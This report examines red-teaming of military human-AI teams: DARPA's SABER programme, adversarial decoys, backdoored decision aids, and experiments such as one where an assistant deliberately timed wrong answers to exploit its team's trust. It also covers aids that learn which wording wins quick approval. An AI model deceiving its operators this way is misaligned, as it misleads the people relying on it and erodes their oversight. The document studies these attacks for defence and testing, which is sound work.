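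The programme covers only part of what a tester of human-AI teams needs. It excludes language models, so it will not show how hostile text affects an intelligence tool. It also does not aim to strengthen the systems, although the red team will share what it learns with the developers. DARPA says the red team's effectiveness will depend partly on decisions by a person supervising the machine. But the main measures in Bastian's presentation are the ground vehicle's average speed and the drone's mission success, neither of which shows whether that person noticed the attack.

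The programme scores its red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. A lower P means more damage, so damaging, quick and cheap attacks get the highest score, R. Including cost makes sense because an enemy's budget is limited. However, R can rise even if the attack does no more damage. With equal weights, P = 0.8 and T = C = 0.6, R is 1.5. If the red team halves its time and cost, R rises to 2.14, which would meet the programme's goal of a 40% improvement although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Commanders should therefore ask for P separately.

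The presentation also seems to calculate P incorrectly for the drone. It divides the mission failure rate by the mission success rate, so a stronger attack would raise P and lower the red team's score. Dividing the success rate under attack by the success rate without attack would avoid this.

DARPA awarded the first known contracts in February 2026. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and Lockheed Martin won one for $4.7 million, according to a copy of the award notice (BidPulsar, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

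No results appear to be public by late 2026, which is unsurprising. The programme manager said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that four months of preparation would come before the first exercise. If those months are counted from February, the ground-vehicle exercise would run until early 2027. The programme is also classified secret, and DARPA has to approve anything its researchers publish, so the lack of published results is not evidence that the attacks failed or succeeded.

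In October 2026, in a DARPA field test separate from SABER, four autonomous ground vehicles searched for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky, and a person had to approve any attack. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that movement and detection were fully autonomous. According to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish news report, the operator received each detection as an image cropped from what the robot had seen. Neither account mentions any attempt to deceive the vehicles. Another test, with soldiers, is due in December, and adding a few decoys to it would show how much an operator can tell from a cropped image.

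### Running a red-team test

The test begins with a threat model, a written statement of who might attack, why and how. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether the enemy wants to interfere with this particular mission, what the enemy could plausibly do to the machine's output, what that would cost, and what repairs the defender could make. Bastian's presentation marks eight points where an attack could enter, from the scene in front of the sensor to the running model. The planner should write down who could reach each point. An enemy battalion could put up decoys near its launchers, for example, but it would probably need help from an intelligence service to alter a supplier's training data.

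The next step is to write rules that state which systems the red team may touch, who can stop the test, and how the unit will restore everything afterwards. The red team should poison only separate copies of the data and model, and nobody may later put those copies into service. Operators should know that attacks may happen during the trial period but not when. Testers should also include ordinary faults and sessions without attacks or faults, so that operators don't become unusually suspicious.

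Giving the red team full knowledge of the machine first saves time. If the team can't do serious damage, attackers with less access will usually fail too, although the team may have chosen a poor attack. If it succeeds, testers can withhold more information in each new trial until the attack stops working, and so learn which secrets are worth protecting.

Testers should score the mission as well as the model. They run matching missions with and without the attack and compare how often the team finds the right target, how often it attacks the wrong one, and how long it takes to recover. They should also ask the operators what they thought was happening. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, from September 2026, warns that ordinary malfunctions and deliberate attacks are hard to tell apart. A team that confuses them may restart the software and carry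 on during an attack, or blame an enemy for a malfunction.

Failed attacks are only limited evidence that the machine is robust. If an attack fails in 30 out of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The result also applies only to the attacks the red team tried.

The red team should attack again after a repair. Developers can often retrain a model quickly to resist one known attack, as RAND's radar experiment showed, but the enemy can change the attack. The retest should therefore include the original attack, new versions designed with knowledge of the repair, and ordinary missions to check that the repair has not made the model worse. The operators should also take part again, because a repair that adds a warning or another step changes their work.

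### Whether a person would catch the attack

A person can catch some attacks easily. A brightly patterned vehicle looks strange to an analyst even if the model misses it, and static on a recording is easy to hear. But when an attack hides an object from the model, there is no detection to review, so the analyst may never open the image.

Spot checks can help analysts find a hidden vehicle that the model has missed. If they open a random share s of the images in which the model found nothing, and the vehicle appears in n of those images, the chance that they open at least one image showing it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Checking 1% of the images gives a 63% chance if the vehicle appears in 100 of them, but only about 10% if it appears in ten. Spot checks are much better at finding a launcher that stays in place for weeks than one that moves every night.

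Plausible wrong outputs are harder to catch because nothing prompts a closer look. In one of RAND's tests, Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed them as "continue forward". Listeners could not perceive the change, so an analyst who played the recording would hear the true message, but one who read only the transcript would see an ordinary order. A poisoned summary misleads readers in the same way, as did the false report about the Chinese ship, although no enemy is known to have caused that error. Even the original image may not expose a good decoy, in which case the operator needs another kind of sensor.

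Operators may not have time to open the source. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), an Army officer at a 2026 exercise in Morocco said that Maven cut a decision that might once have taken two or three hours to three minutes, and that a person approved the target. If reading the machine's output and passing orders take up most of those minutes, the approval adds little protection against a plausible falsehood.

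Testers should report separate catch rates for visible and plausible attacks. A team that catches 90% of visible attacks and 10% of plausible ones would catch 50% overall in a trial with equal numbers of each. An enemy who learned this would use only plausible attacks, and the team would then catch only 10%.

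## Testing against attacks on the operators' trust

A plausible false output does the most damage when operators have stopped checking, usually because the machine has been right. An enemy who has corrupted a decision aid therefore gains by letting it work properly until the crew checks less of its advice, then having it give wrong answers in the cases that matter. A backdoor suits this purpose well because it stays hidden until its trigger appears.

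### Why trust lags behind accuracy

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple model of how experience shapes trust. It treats a person's trust as an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for unknown proportions. The mean is

trust = (1 + w_s·n_s) / (2 + w_s·n_s + w_f·n_f),

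where n_s and n_f count the machine's successes and failures so far, and w_s and w_f set how much each success or failure matters to this person. With no experience, trust is 0.5. The model reflects three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends heavily on what it was a moment before, failures usually count for more than successes, and trust settles down with repeated use. An attacker can exploit the settling down.

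Suppose both weights are 1. After 8 successes and 2 failures, trust is 9/12 = 0.75. The enemy then takes control, and the aid gets 2 of the next five cases right and 3 wrong. Trust falls only to 11/17 = 0.65, although the aid's accuracy on those five cases is 0.40. Trust falls more slowly when the aid has a longer good record. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the same five cases would move trust from 0.79 to 0.78.

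People who react more strongly to failures notice sooner, but they also undervalue an honest aid:

| Weight on failures | Trust after 8 right, 2 wrong (accuracy 0.80) | Trust after 2 more right, 3 more wrong (recent accuracy 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

These figures assume that the operator learns of every error. In the field, she may not find out for months that a summary left something out or that a launcher was a decoy, and until then she counts the case as a success. If she discovers none of the three errors, she counts 13 successes and 2 failures, and her trust rises to 14/17 = 0.82 while the aid's accuracy halves.

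The model has some experimental support. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), Guo and Yang tested it on data from 39 people working with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission, and its typical prediction error was 0.072. But the model weights an error from last month the same as one from this morning, and real operators probably forget old cases faster.

### How often to check the advice

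Suppose an operator independently checks a random share q of the aid's advice, and a check always reveals an error. On average, she accepts (1 − q)/q wrong answers before she catches one. If the share she checks equals 1 minus her trust, a better aid leaves her more exposed, because she checks less of its advice. After 8 successes in 10, her trust is 0.75, so she checks a quarter of the advice and accepts an average of three wrong answers before catching one. After 98 successes in 100, her trust is 0.97, so she checks about 3% and accepts an average of 33.

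A unit should therefore base the minimum share of advice it checks on how many undetected errors it can tolerate, and keep to that minimum however well the aid has performed. If it can tolerate four, it has to check 20% of the advice. If even one is too many, as in approving a strike, it has to check every case.

One wrong answer doesn't prove that anybody has attacked the aid, because aids that haven't been attacked also make mistakes. Recent checks alone are more informative than the full record. If a unit raises an alarm when at least five checks in a batch of ten find errors, an uncompromised aid with 80% accuracy would trigger it in about 3% of batches, and an aid whose accuracy had dropped to 40% would trigger it in 83%. An enemy who corrupts only a few important answers would stay below any such limit, which is another reason to check important cases every time.

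### An assistant that turned against its team

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack on 25 teams of three university students. Each team played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the members first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and talked it over. Each member then divided points among the three people and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points given to whoever was right, and the game then revealed the correct answer.

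For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. In the other 15, it acted as an attacker and chose when to give a wrong answer by predicting how the team's trust would respond. One version of the attacker made these predictions with the Beta model, adapted for groups, and the other used a small neural network trained on data from the game. The students did not know that the assistant could become an attacker.

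Both attackers lowered the teams' average scores compared with the honest rounds, but the evidence is much stronger for the neural network. For the 13 teams that faced it, a drop that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 times if the attack had no effect (p < 0.01). For the 12 teams that faced the Beta version, the figure is 12 in 100 (p = 0.12), which is too weak to establish harm, but 12 teams are too few to rule it out. The neural network did significantly more damage than the Beta version (p < 0.05). Musaffar and colleagues published the work in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

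No team kept an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the drop. Practice may have hidden some of the harm, since teams should get better at judging each other. It is also unclear how much of the harm came from misplaced trust, because an assistant that is wrong more often gives a team less useful information even if nobody planned the errors. A third group, with an assistant that made the same number of errors at random, would have shown how much the planning added.

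The students grew suspicious under the neural network's attack and gave the assistant's answers fewer and fewer points, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent significant harm. The teams also did not learn to favour their best player or discount their worst. Testers should record whose judgement operators turn to after they lose trust in the machine, because it may not be the most reliable person's.

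The results also show the limits of the Beta model. The group version predicted how the students divided their points less accurately than assuming that everybody got an equal share. The neural network, which used the average results of the last five rounds, predicted best. This fits the suspicion that recent experience counts for more than it does in the formula, so real operators may lose trust faster than in the worked example. The formula can explain why a lag occurs, but it isn't reliable enough for testers to predict how long a particular crew will take to notice.

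### More errors need not do more harm

Few security researchers have studied the operator, and those who design attacks on models or defences against them have mostly tested the models alone. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors. Four of the nine were about trust, and none fell into their category for effects on decision-making. The list leaves out much of the research on deception in psychology and military studies, so the count understates how much is known about the subject.

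Fan and colleagues then simulated an operator who handles ten tasks in a row with an aid that an enemy can attack during any task. The operator accepts the aid's answer while her reliance on it is above a threshold and otherwise decides for herself. Harm was greatest with two attacks and levelled off or fell with more, because repeated errors made the operator stop using the aid. Errors spread out over the ten tasks did more harm than consecutive ones.

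The best number of attacks depends on settings that nobody has measured in real crews. When Fan and colleagues compared the timing of two attacks, reliance started at 0.80, each new case made up a fifth of the updated value, and an attacked case scored 0.3. If only the aid's performance affects reliance, one attack lowers it to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, exactly the threshold below which the operator takes over. An immediate second attack lowers it to 0.62, which triggers the takeover. A slightly warier operator would have taken over after the first. The specific number of two is therefore less believable than the general point that rare errors can do more damage than frequent ones. If red teams attack as often as possible, the crew may quickly abandon the aid and do well, and the testers may never see the damage that rare errors can cause.

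Abandoning the aid helped in the main simulation because the operator was right 90% of the time and the aid only 80%. When the honest aid is better than the operator, an attack succeeds just by driving her away from it. This may also take little effort if the aid is new. In the Beta model with both weights at 1, an aid whose first three answers are wrong has a trust of 0.20 and needs 11 right answers in a row to reach 0.75. If failures weigh three times as much, it needs 29. Testers should therefore continue a trial after the attack has ended and the machine is sound again, and measure how long the crew keeps rejecting good advice.

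### Independent judgement

Adding people to a team doesn't protect it from wrong advice if they all see the same advice. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested 17 people in virtual-reality headsets. They viewed a landscape from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A red or blue marker around the object showed an AI system's answer. Baker and colleagues later used a computer to combine the individual answers into every possible team of eight. In simulated darkness, a majority vote was right 99.0% of the time when the marker was right and 42.6% when it was wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. The members of these teams never spoke to each other, so the study can't show whether discussion would have exposed the error or spread it.

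Asking people to judge before they see the machine's advice should make their errors less alike. The students in Musaffar and colleagues' study did this in every round and were still harmed, so a first answer isn't enough if the team can abandon it after discussion. However, the students' first answers did leave a record, and a unit could use such a record to require a second look whenever most members had disagreed with the machine before seeing its advice.

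*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the drone study, gives some support for delaying the advice. The marker showed the AI system's answer either at once or after a delay of roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds. When the answer was wrong, individuals were right 50.2% of the time with instant advice and 61.1% with delayed advice. For simulated teams of eight, the figures were 74% and 100%.

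The delayed AI system was also more reliable, with 90% accuracy compared with 78%, so the study can't isolate the effect of the delay. People would probably trust a more reliable system more, in which case the true benefit of waiting is larger than it looks. But some participants may have pressed the button before the delayed advice appeared, which would make the delay seem to protect against bad advice more than it does. The perfect team score also rests on few cases, since each condition had 150 objects and the 90% accurate system was wrong on only about 15.

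A one-second delay barely slows a crew, but a full independent judgement may take several minutes. A crew that doesn't have time to make one for every case could do so for a random share, which would also let it detect a decline in the aid's accuracy.

Operators need to judge the AI's answers using something outside the compromised system. Fan and colleagues suggest that operators ask the AI to explain its answer and look for inconsistencies, but an enemy who controls the answer may also control the explanation. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI justifies wrong answers with the same template it uses for right ones. Its premise is that attackers rarely need to be correct, only to sound reasonable. The experiment measures success by how much users say they trust a wrong answer, so a military version should also record whether they act on it.

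A second AI system may not be a safe referee either. Musaffar and colleagues gave four language models the record of each round, including what the team members said to each other, and asked them to divide the points. All four did significantly worse in the attacked rounds. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, but a tester should attack the referee before relying on it.

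### Planted checks

A planted check is a case with a known answer, hidden among the ordinary work. Testers can use it to test the machine by giving it an image that experts have already labelled, or to test the operator by showing her wrong advice and recording whether she rejects it. Someone outside the crew has to know which cases are planted, so that nobody fires on a false target. The cases also have to look ordinary, since an operator who recognises them will be more careful with them than with the rest.

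The most detailed study of the idea is Wan, Yoon and colleagues' *DASH* (2025), which is unrelated to the Air Force experiments of the same name. Its team consists of ground vehicles, an AI system that classifies their images, a human analyst, and a command centre that keeps a shared model of what each member is doing and how far to trust it. To test the members, the centre plants objects for the vehicles to photograph, false detections for the AI system and previously verified images for the analyst. When a member fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI system or replaces the analyst.

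Everything in this study was simulated, including the analyst and the enemy's chances of success. The paper gives the mission success rate under the heaviest attack as about 80% in the abstract, 70% in the results and 60% in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% for a team with no defences. A fairer comparison is with a team that has the same shared model and repairs but no planted checks. With the most vulnerable members and a moderate rate of attack, the planted checks raised mission success from about 60% to over 80%. According to the conclusion, the full system needed 20–30% more resources to run than the others.

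The design also has two weaknesses against attacks on trust. Members gain trust by agreeing with each other, so if a corrupted AI system persuades the analyst, both of their scores rise. The centre also plants checks mainly when a member's score falls below 0.3, but the score covers the member's whole record and so is slow to reflect a change in behaviour. Suppose a member agreed with the others in 90 of its first 100 tasks and then fails every task. By Wan and colleagues' formula, counting time in tasks, its score would take about 150 more tasks to fall that low. The enemy would again benefit from a period of good service. Planting checks at random times, whatever the member's record, would remove this advantage.

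Testers should also be slow to blame a person for one failure. An honest analyst who is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least one of ten planted checks. Replacing her after a single error, as the simulated centre does, would soon leave a real unit short of analysts.

Like ordinary accuracy tests, planted checks will usually miss a backdoor. They are better at showing whether operators have stopped checking the advice, which a unit can measure without knowing the enemy's method. As a related defence, Fan and colleagues propose randomly comparing two sources, such as a map and a camera, so that an enemy can't predict which advice will go unchecked, but they did not test it.

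### Brain signals

Baker and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a person's brain registers the right answer even when they follow the wrong advice. Participants wore a cap of electrodes, and software learned to use the brain activity just after the marker appeared to estimate whether each person's decision would be correct. When the AI system was wrong, teams of eight that used only these estimates were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 42.6% for a majority vote and 54.4% when members' votes counted in proportion to their stated confidence. Across all the trials in darkness, teams using the estimates were right 91.4% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a majority vote.

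The 68.3% is probably too high, because the software made its final estimates for each person on all valid trials, apparently including some it had learned from. The comparison of 24,310 possible teams is also much weaker evidence than that number suggests, because the same 17 people make up all of them. The 2026 study used only estimates for trials that the software had not learned from. With instant wrong advice, adding the brain signals to people's own answers raised the accuracy of eight-person teams from 74.2% to 81.8%, a smaller but still useful gain. However, the software also selected the response times and the part of the session in which each person's signals were clearest, which may have inflated the result. The two papers report the same number of participants, average age and number of women, so the second may not be an independent replication.

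A unit could get a similar benefit without recording brain signals. The best individual in each simulated team of eight was right 82.6% of the time against wrong advice, compared with 68.3% using brain signals. Some of that lead is luck, because someone in each team would score highest even by chance. But if the same people keep resisting bad advice, the unit could use planted checks to identify them and give them the final decision. The brain-signal method currently needs a calibrated cap and a separate model for each person, and none of these studies used it on a live team.

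### From students to trained crews

The trivia study is good evidence that an assistant can exploit trust it has earned, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a crew would suffer. The students had an unusually good chance of catching the attacker because the game revealed the right answer after every round. A targeting cell may wait days for a strike assessment and may never learn whether a detection it rejected was correct, so the experiment probably understates the danger in this respect.

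The same feedback helped the attacker, which could not predict the team's trust without data on who had been right. Musaffar and colleagues believe this requirement makes their attack largely ineffective in the real world. Their method would probably work poorly without that data, but an enemy who waits several months before using a backdoor doesn't need it.

Crews also have resources that the students lacked. They know their subject and their colleagues' strengths, and they can consult other sensors and headquarters. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, which is a reason to expect trained people to do better. Strict procedures also help. For example, a rule that two people must open the original image applies however much they trust the machine. On the other hand, half a year of reliable service builds far more trust than ten rounds of honest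 advice on trivia, and a tired crew under fire has less time to be suspicious.

A more realistic test would use serving crews who have all worked with the unaltered aid for the same number of weeks. One group then keeps that aid, a second gets a version with extra errors at random, and a third gets a version with the same number of errors at moments the red team has chosen. Comparing the first two groups shows the harm from lower accuracy, and comparing the last two shows how much the attack on trust adds. The crews should not know when the change comes, and they should learn the outcome of each case with the same delay as in the field. Testers need to recruit enough crews, not just enough operators, because three operators who discuss every answer count as one data point. A later trial can add a hijacked agent that takes actions as well as giving advice.

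## How operators and machines adapt to each other and drift

A crew and its decision aid keep changing each other even without enemy interference, and game theory offers an exact way to describe this mutual adaptation. A policy is a rule that determines what a partner does in each situation. In a cooperative game, both partners receive the same reward, and two policies form a solution if neither partner could raise that reward by changing policy alone. Many tasks have several such solutions, called conventions. In mutual adaptation, both policies change over repeated rounds, each in response to the other.

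Suppose an operator and a drone have to watch a valley. The drone can take the north and the operator the south, or the other way round. Either convention works if both partners follow it, but if each follows a different one, they both watch the same half and leave the other unwatched.

### Why partners who both give way can keep missing each other

After each mismatch, let the operator switch to the other convention with probability h and the machine with probability m, without consulting each other. They match in the next round if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

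h(1 − m) + m(1 − h).

If the operator and the machine each switch 90% of the time when they are mismatched, the probability that they match in a given round is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so they need 5.6 rounds on average. They behave like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. If the machine stays fixed and the operator still switches 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9 and they need 1.1 rounds on average.

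A machine does even worse if its designers assumed that the operator never changes (h = 0). Under that assumption, the machine should switch after every mismatch (m = 1), and the pair would match at once. But if the real operator switches 90% of the time, the probability of a match in each round is only 0.1, and the pair needs ten rounds on average. Never switching is also a poor choice for the machine when the operator switches only 10% of the time, because the pair would need ten rounds on average, compared with 1.1 if the machine always switched. The machine therefore needs some estimate of how the operator will respond to it.

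*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that arises when a machine treats the human as fixed. The machine's own actions may cause her to change again, and the pair can oscillate or drift without settling on a convention. In the valley, the operator and the drone could agree by radio who takes the north, but the problem is more serious when jamming cuts the link or when neither partner has noticed that there is a choice to make.

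### Training a machine for partners who adapt

Training two learning machines together is one way to get each used to a partner that changes, but it can leave them poor at working with other partners. Biswas and colleagues tried this with nine pairs in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game. Each pair had to prepare one of three dishes without communicating, and each dish needed ingredients from both sides of the kitchen. The agents succeeded every time with the partner they had trained with, but only 18.75% of the time with partners from other pairs. Different pairs had often settled on different dishes, which explains part of the drop. But even agents that had settled on the same dish frequently failed together, which suggests that each pair had developed private signals unrelated to cooking.

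NestRL trains the partners in turn instead. Biswas and colleagues began with simple, fixed agents written by hand. They trained a set of followers to adapt to these agents, then froze the followers so that they still reacted to a partner but stopped learning. They then trained the machine with the frozen followers. It had to infer which follower it was paired with from the history of play, which a neural network condensed into a short summary of the partner.

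The followers stop learning before the machine starts, so the two cannot invent private signals together. Biswas and colleagues prove this under assumptions that include the following: the handwritten agents use no private signals, and some policy could coordinate perfectly with every follower. The proof does not show that the machine will work well with people, who may adapt quite differently from the followers.

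In tests with new followers, all six model designs did better with this training than with their usual training. The gains ranged from 19 to 57 percentage points and were statistically significant for four of the six. The success rate of NestRL's own design rose from 63% to 82%, while that of one competitor rose from 35% to 92%, so the order of training matters more than the design. With their usual training, the five competing designs succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that never adapted but only 35–56% of the time with partners that did, so all five would have passed a trial with scripted operators.

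NestRL succeeded largely by taking the lead. It committed to a dish before its partner in about 80% of episodes, compared with 23–46% for the competitors, and when it led, its partners adopted its choice 84% of the time. This works because, as in the switching example, a partner who readily gives way does best with one who doesn't. It makes no difference who chooses the dish in the kitchen, but in a targeting cell a commander may want the analyst to choose what to look for, even if the team then takes longer to coordinate.

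The machine was much worse at recovering from a wrong guess. In a harder version of the game, where each partner could make only some of the dishes, it picked up one ingredient and used the partner's reaction to infer what the partner could make. It succeeded 77% of the time overall. But when its first ingredient didn't suit the partner, it changed course in 61% of episodes and succeeded in only 21% of those, a success rate of about 13% after a bad start.

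Biswas and colleagues also tested NestRL with 25 people, who played ten episodes with it and ten with PACE, the strongest competitor under the usual training. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Success rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. This is good evidence that people benefit too, although PACE with the new training would have been a fairer comparison, because it had done as well as NestRL with artificial partners. People also played for only minutes, with a machine whose underlying model did not change, so the study provides little evidence about what happens to a crew whose machine is retrained over months.

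### Who adapts to whom

Once an operator and a machine have settled into stable behavior, the result may suit the machine's objective better than the operator's. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) describes three experiments, each with 20 participants, who were asked to make a bar on a screen as short as possible by moving a mouse or touching the screen. The bar's height depended on the participant's position h and on a hidden position m that the machine controlled. The machine's goal partly conflicted with the participant's.

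In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m to reduce its own cost, ½m² − hm + h². For any given h this cost is lowest at m = h, so a machine that adjusted quickly matched the person's position almost at once. People took advantage of this and ended with a shorter bar than when the machine adjusted slowly. In the third experiment, the machine tested stronger and weaker reactions to the person's movements and shifted towards whichever reduced its own cost. This eventually led people to the outcome that was best for the machine, at their expense, even though each person responded sensibly to the bar she saw.

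Something similar could happen if developers tuned an aid to increase the share of its recommendations that operators accept. The aid might learn which wording or timing gets quick approval, and an operator could check less and less while still reacting reasonably each time. This is speculation, because Chasnov and colleagues built the conflict into a simple game and their participants had no relevant expertise. But their results show that the speed and method of a machine's learning can determine the behavior a pair settles into, even with the same people and task.

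### When operators' decisions become training data

Retraining a model on its operators' decisions, as Maven's developers do, can also cause drift. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) defines this kind of feedback loop as one in which a decision changes the data that developers later use to train or check the model. There is no loop if an item would enter the data with the same label whatever the operator decided.

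Suppose the machine raises 1,000 alerts, 200 of them false, and operators accept 95% of the true alerts and 60% of the false ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 800 true alerts | 760 | 40 |
| 200 false alerts | 120 | 80 |

Of the 880 "confirmed" labels, 120 are wrong, or 13.6%. The rejections are even less reliable, as 40 of the 120 are real targets.

The effect of retraining depends on which objects the operators mislabeled. If the false alerts are all decoys of one type, 60% of the labels for that type are "launcher", so a model that learns the most common label for each type of object will keep reporting every decoy. If operators had accepted fewer than half of these false alerts, the same retraining would have taught the model to ignore the decoys.

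The labels can also get worse while the model appears to improve. If operators come to trust the aid more and accept 80% of the false alerts, they will confirm 160 false alerts and 760 true ones in the next 1,000, so 17.4% of the 920 confirmed labels will be wrong. A developer who counted acceptances as successes would see measured accuracy rise from 88% to 92%, although still only 80% of the alerts are true.

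Real targets can disappear from view in the same way. If operators reject most reports of launchers under camouflage nets, the retrained model may stop reporting them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on doctors who override a clinical system's recommendations, points out that nobody can override a recommendation that no longer appears, so overrides can't correct the model's mistake. Acceptances are ambiguous as training data, because a doctor who accepts nearly everything without thinking produces the same label as one who has checked.

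### Whether retraining improves the model or spoils it

This kind of feedback can also help. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses a series of models, each trained to reproduce the decisions people made with the previous one. The next model is better if people improve on the current model's answers, and worse if they make them worse. The process stops when the people and the model perform equally well, which can happen well below the best possible performance. Without an independent source of correct answers, an organisation can't tell whether its models are getting better or worse.

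The formula for team accuracy shows how this could work in a targeting cell. Let a be the old model's accuracy, r the share of cases the team gets right when the model is right, and c the share of the model's errors that the team catches. If each new model reproduces the team's decisions exactly, its accuracy will equal the team's accuracy with the old model, a·r + (1 − a)·c. Repeated retraining then settles at c / (1 − r + c), which is 88.9% if r is 95% and c is 40%. A model that starts at 60% accuracy would rise to 73%, then 80%, then 84%, while one that starts at 95% would fall to 92%, then 91%. If the operators' catch rate fell to 20% during retraining, accuracy would settle at 80% instead. The calculation assumes that r and c otherwise stay the same and that the model learns perfectly, which no real model does.

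Sühr and colleagues tested people's side of this process with 1,408 participants. Each solved ten problems, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with recommendations from models of varying quality. Participants improved on the recommendation at many levels of model quality, but they sometimes submitted a worse answer, even though comparing the two was fairly easy. Paying them for good answers didn't help. Sühr and colleagues estimate from these responses that performance would settle at about 92% of the maximum value after repeated retraining, but they didn't actually retrain a series of models. Results would probably be worse in targeting, because an analyst can't add up a detection's value to check whether she has improved it.

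Medical evidence suggests that even experts can make training data worse by following AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue images before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. Over 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times, and right advice led them to correct an error 29 times. A developer who trained on the final judgements instead of the first would therefore have had nine more wrong labels. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, including those with right advice, so the rate must have been higher when the advice was wrong.

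*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models that learn partly from their own predictions and found that retraining on new data improved accuracy but increased bias. In a military setting, a model might get better at recognizing common vehicles, which dominate the accuracy score, so the score could rise while the model's mistakes on rare vehicles become more lopsided.

The surest way to limit the damage is to get some labels from people who haven't seen the model's answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used three readers who reviewed the cases independently and then met to agree on a grade. A targeting cell could do the same for a small random sample, as long as it includes images without alerts. Otherwise, launchers under nets that the model missed would stay hidden.

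### Skill, judgement and local habits

Even if developers never retrain the machine, the operator still changes. She may lose the skill to do the work unaided, because she now rarely searches whole images. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that the person meant to check a medical system may gradually become less able to do so, but it provides no measurements. For targeting cells, this remains a plausible hypothesis.

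If operators do lose their ability to catch the machine's errors, the loss would barely show in ordinary results. Suppose an operator goes from catching 40% of the machine's errors to catching 20%, but still decides correctly 95% of the time when the machine is right. In clear weather, with a machine that is 90% accurate, the team's accuracy would fall only from 89.5% to 87.5%. In fog, with a machine that is 60% accurate, it would fall from 73% to 65%. A unit that had worked in good weather for a year might not discover the problem until conditions worsened and it most needed the operator's skill.

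Operators may also start to make the same judgments as one another. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites research by Fügener and colleagues indicating that repeated AI advice can erode the knowledge that let each person complement the machine. Suppose three analysts are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they have all learned to see images as the machine does and make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time, a drop that can't be detected from their individual scores.

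*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* provides experimental evidence that a machine's influence on human choices can last. It compared groups of players whose first generation had learned from machine players with groups that had only human examples. The odds that a player's move matched the machine's were about three times as high in the groups with machine teachers in the first generation, and still nearly twice as high in the fourth. But the machines had found a good strategy, and players in these groups also earned higher rewards. Players in human-only groups who discovered the best strategy independently also began to play more like the machine. Convergence is therefore a problem mainly when the machine is wrong, or when a unit counts several people's agreement as independent confirmation.

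A third change, harder to see from inside the unit, is that operators and machines can develop habits that suit only one environment. An analyst in the desert may learn that two detections close together are almost always a launcher and its support lorry, and stop checking the second. The same habit would lead to errors over farmland, where tractors and trailers also stand in pairs. The Patriot crews of 2003, whose training prepared them poorly for operating among friendly aircraft, come closest to a documented military case. But Patriot's computer followed fixed rules, so this is evidence about people's habits rather than mutual adaptation.

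### How seldom researchers study both sides

There is still little research on mutual adaptation. Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works on adaptive collaboration and found that both sides adapted in only seven. Only the human adapted in 12, only the machine in eight, and neither in 23. Just 11 works observed people for more than one episode, although skill loss and convergence can only appear over time. Moghaddam and Alipour selected works to cover as many mechanisms as possible rather than to represent the field, so seven in 50 is a rough sign of a gap and can't be used to estimate how common such studies are.

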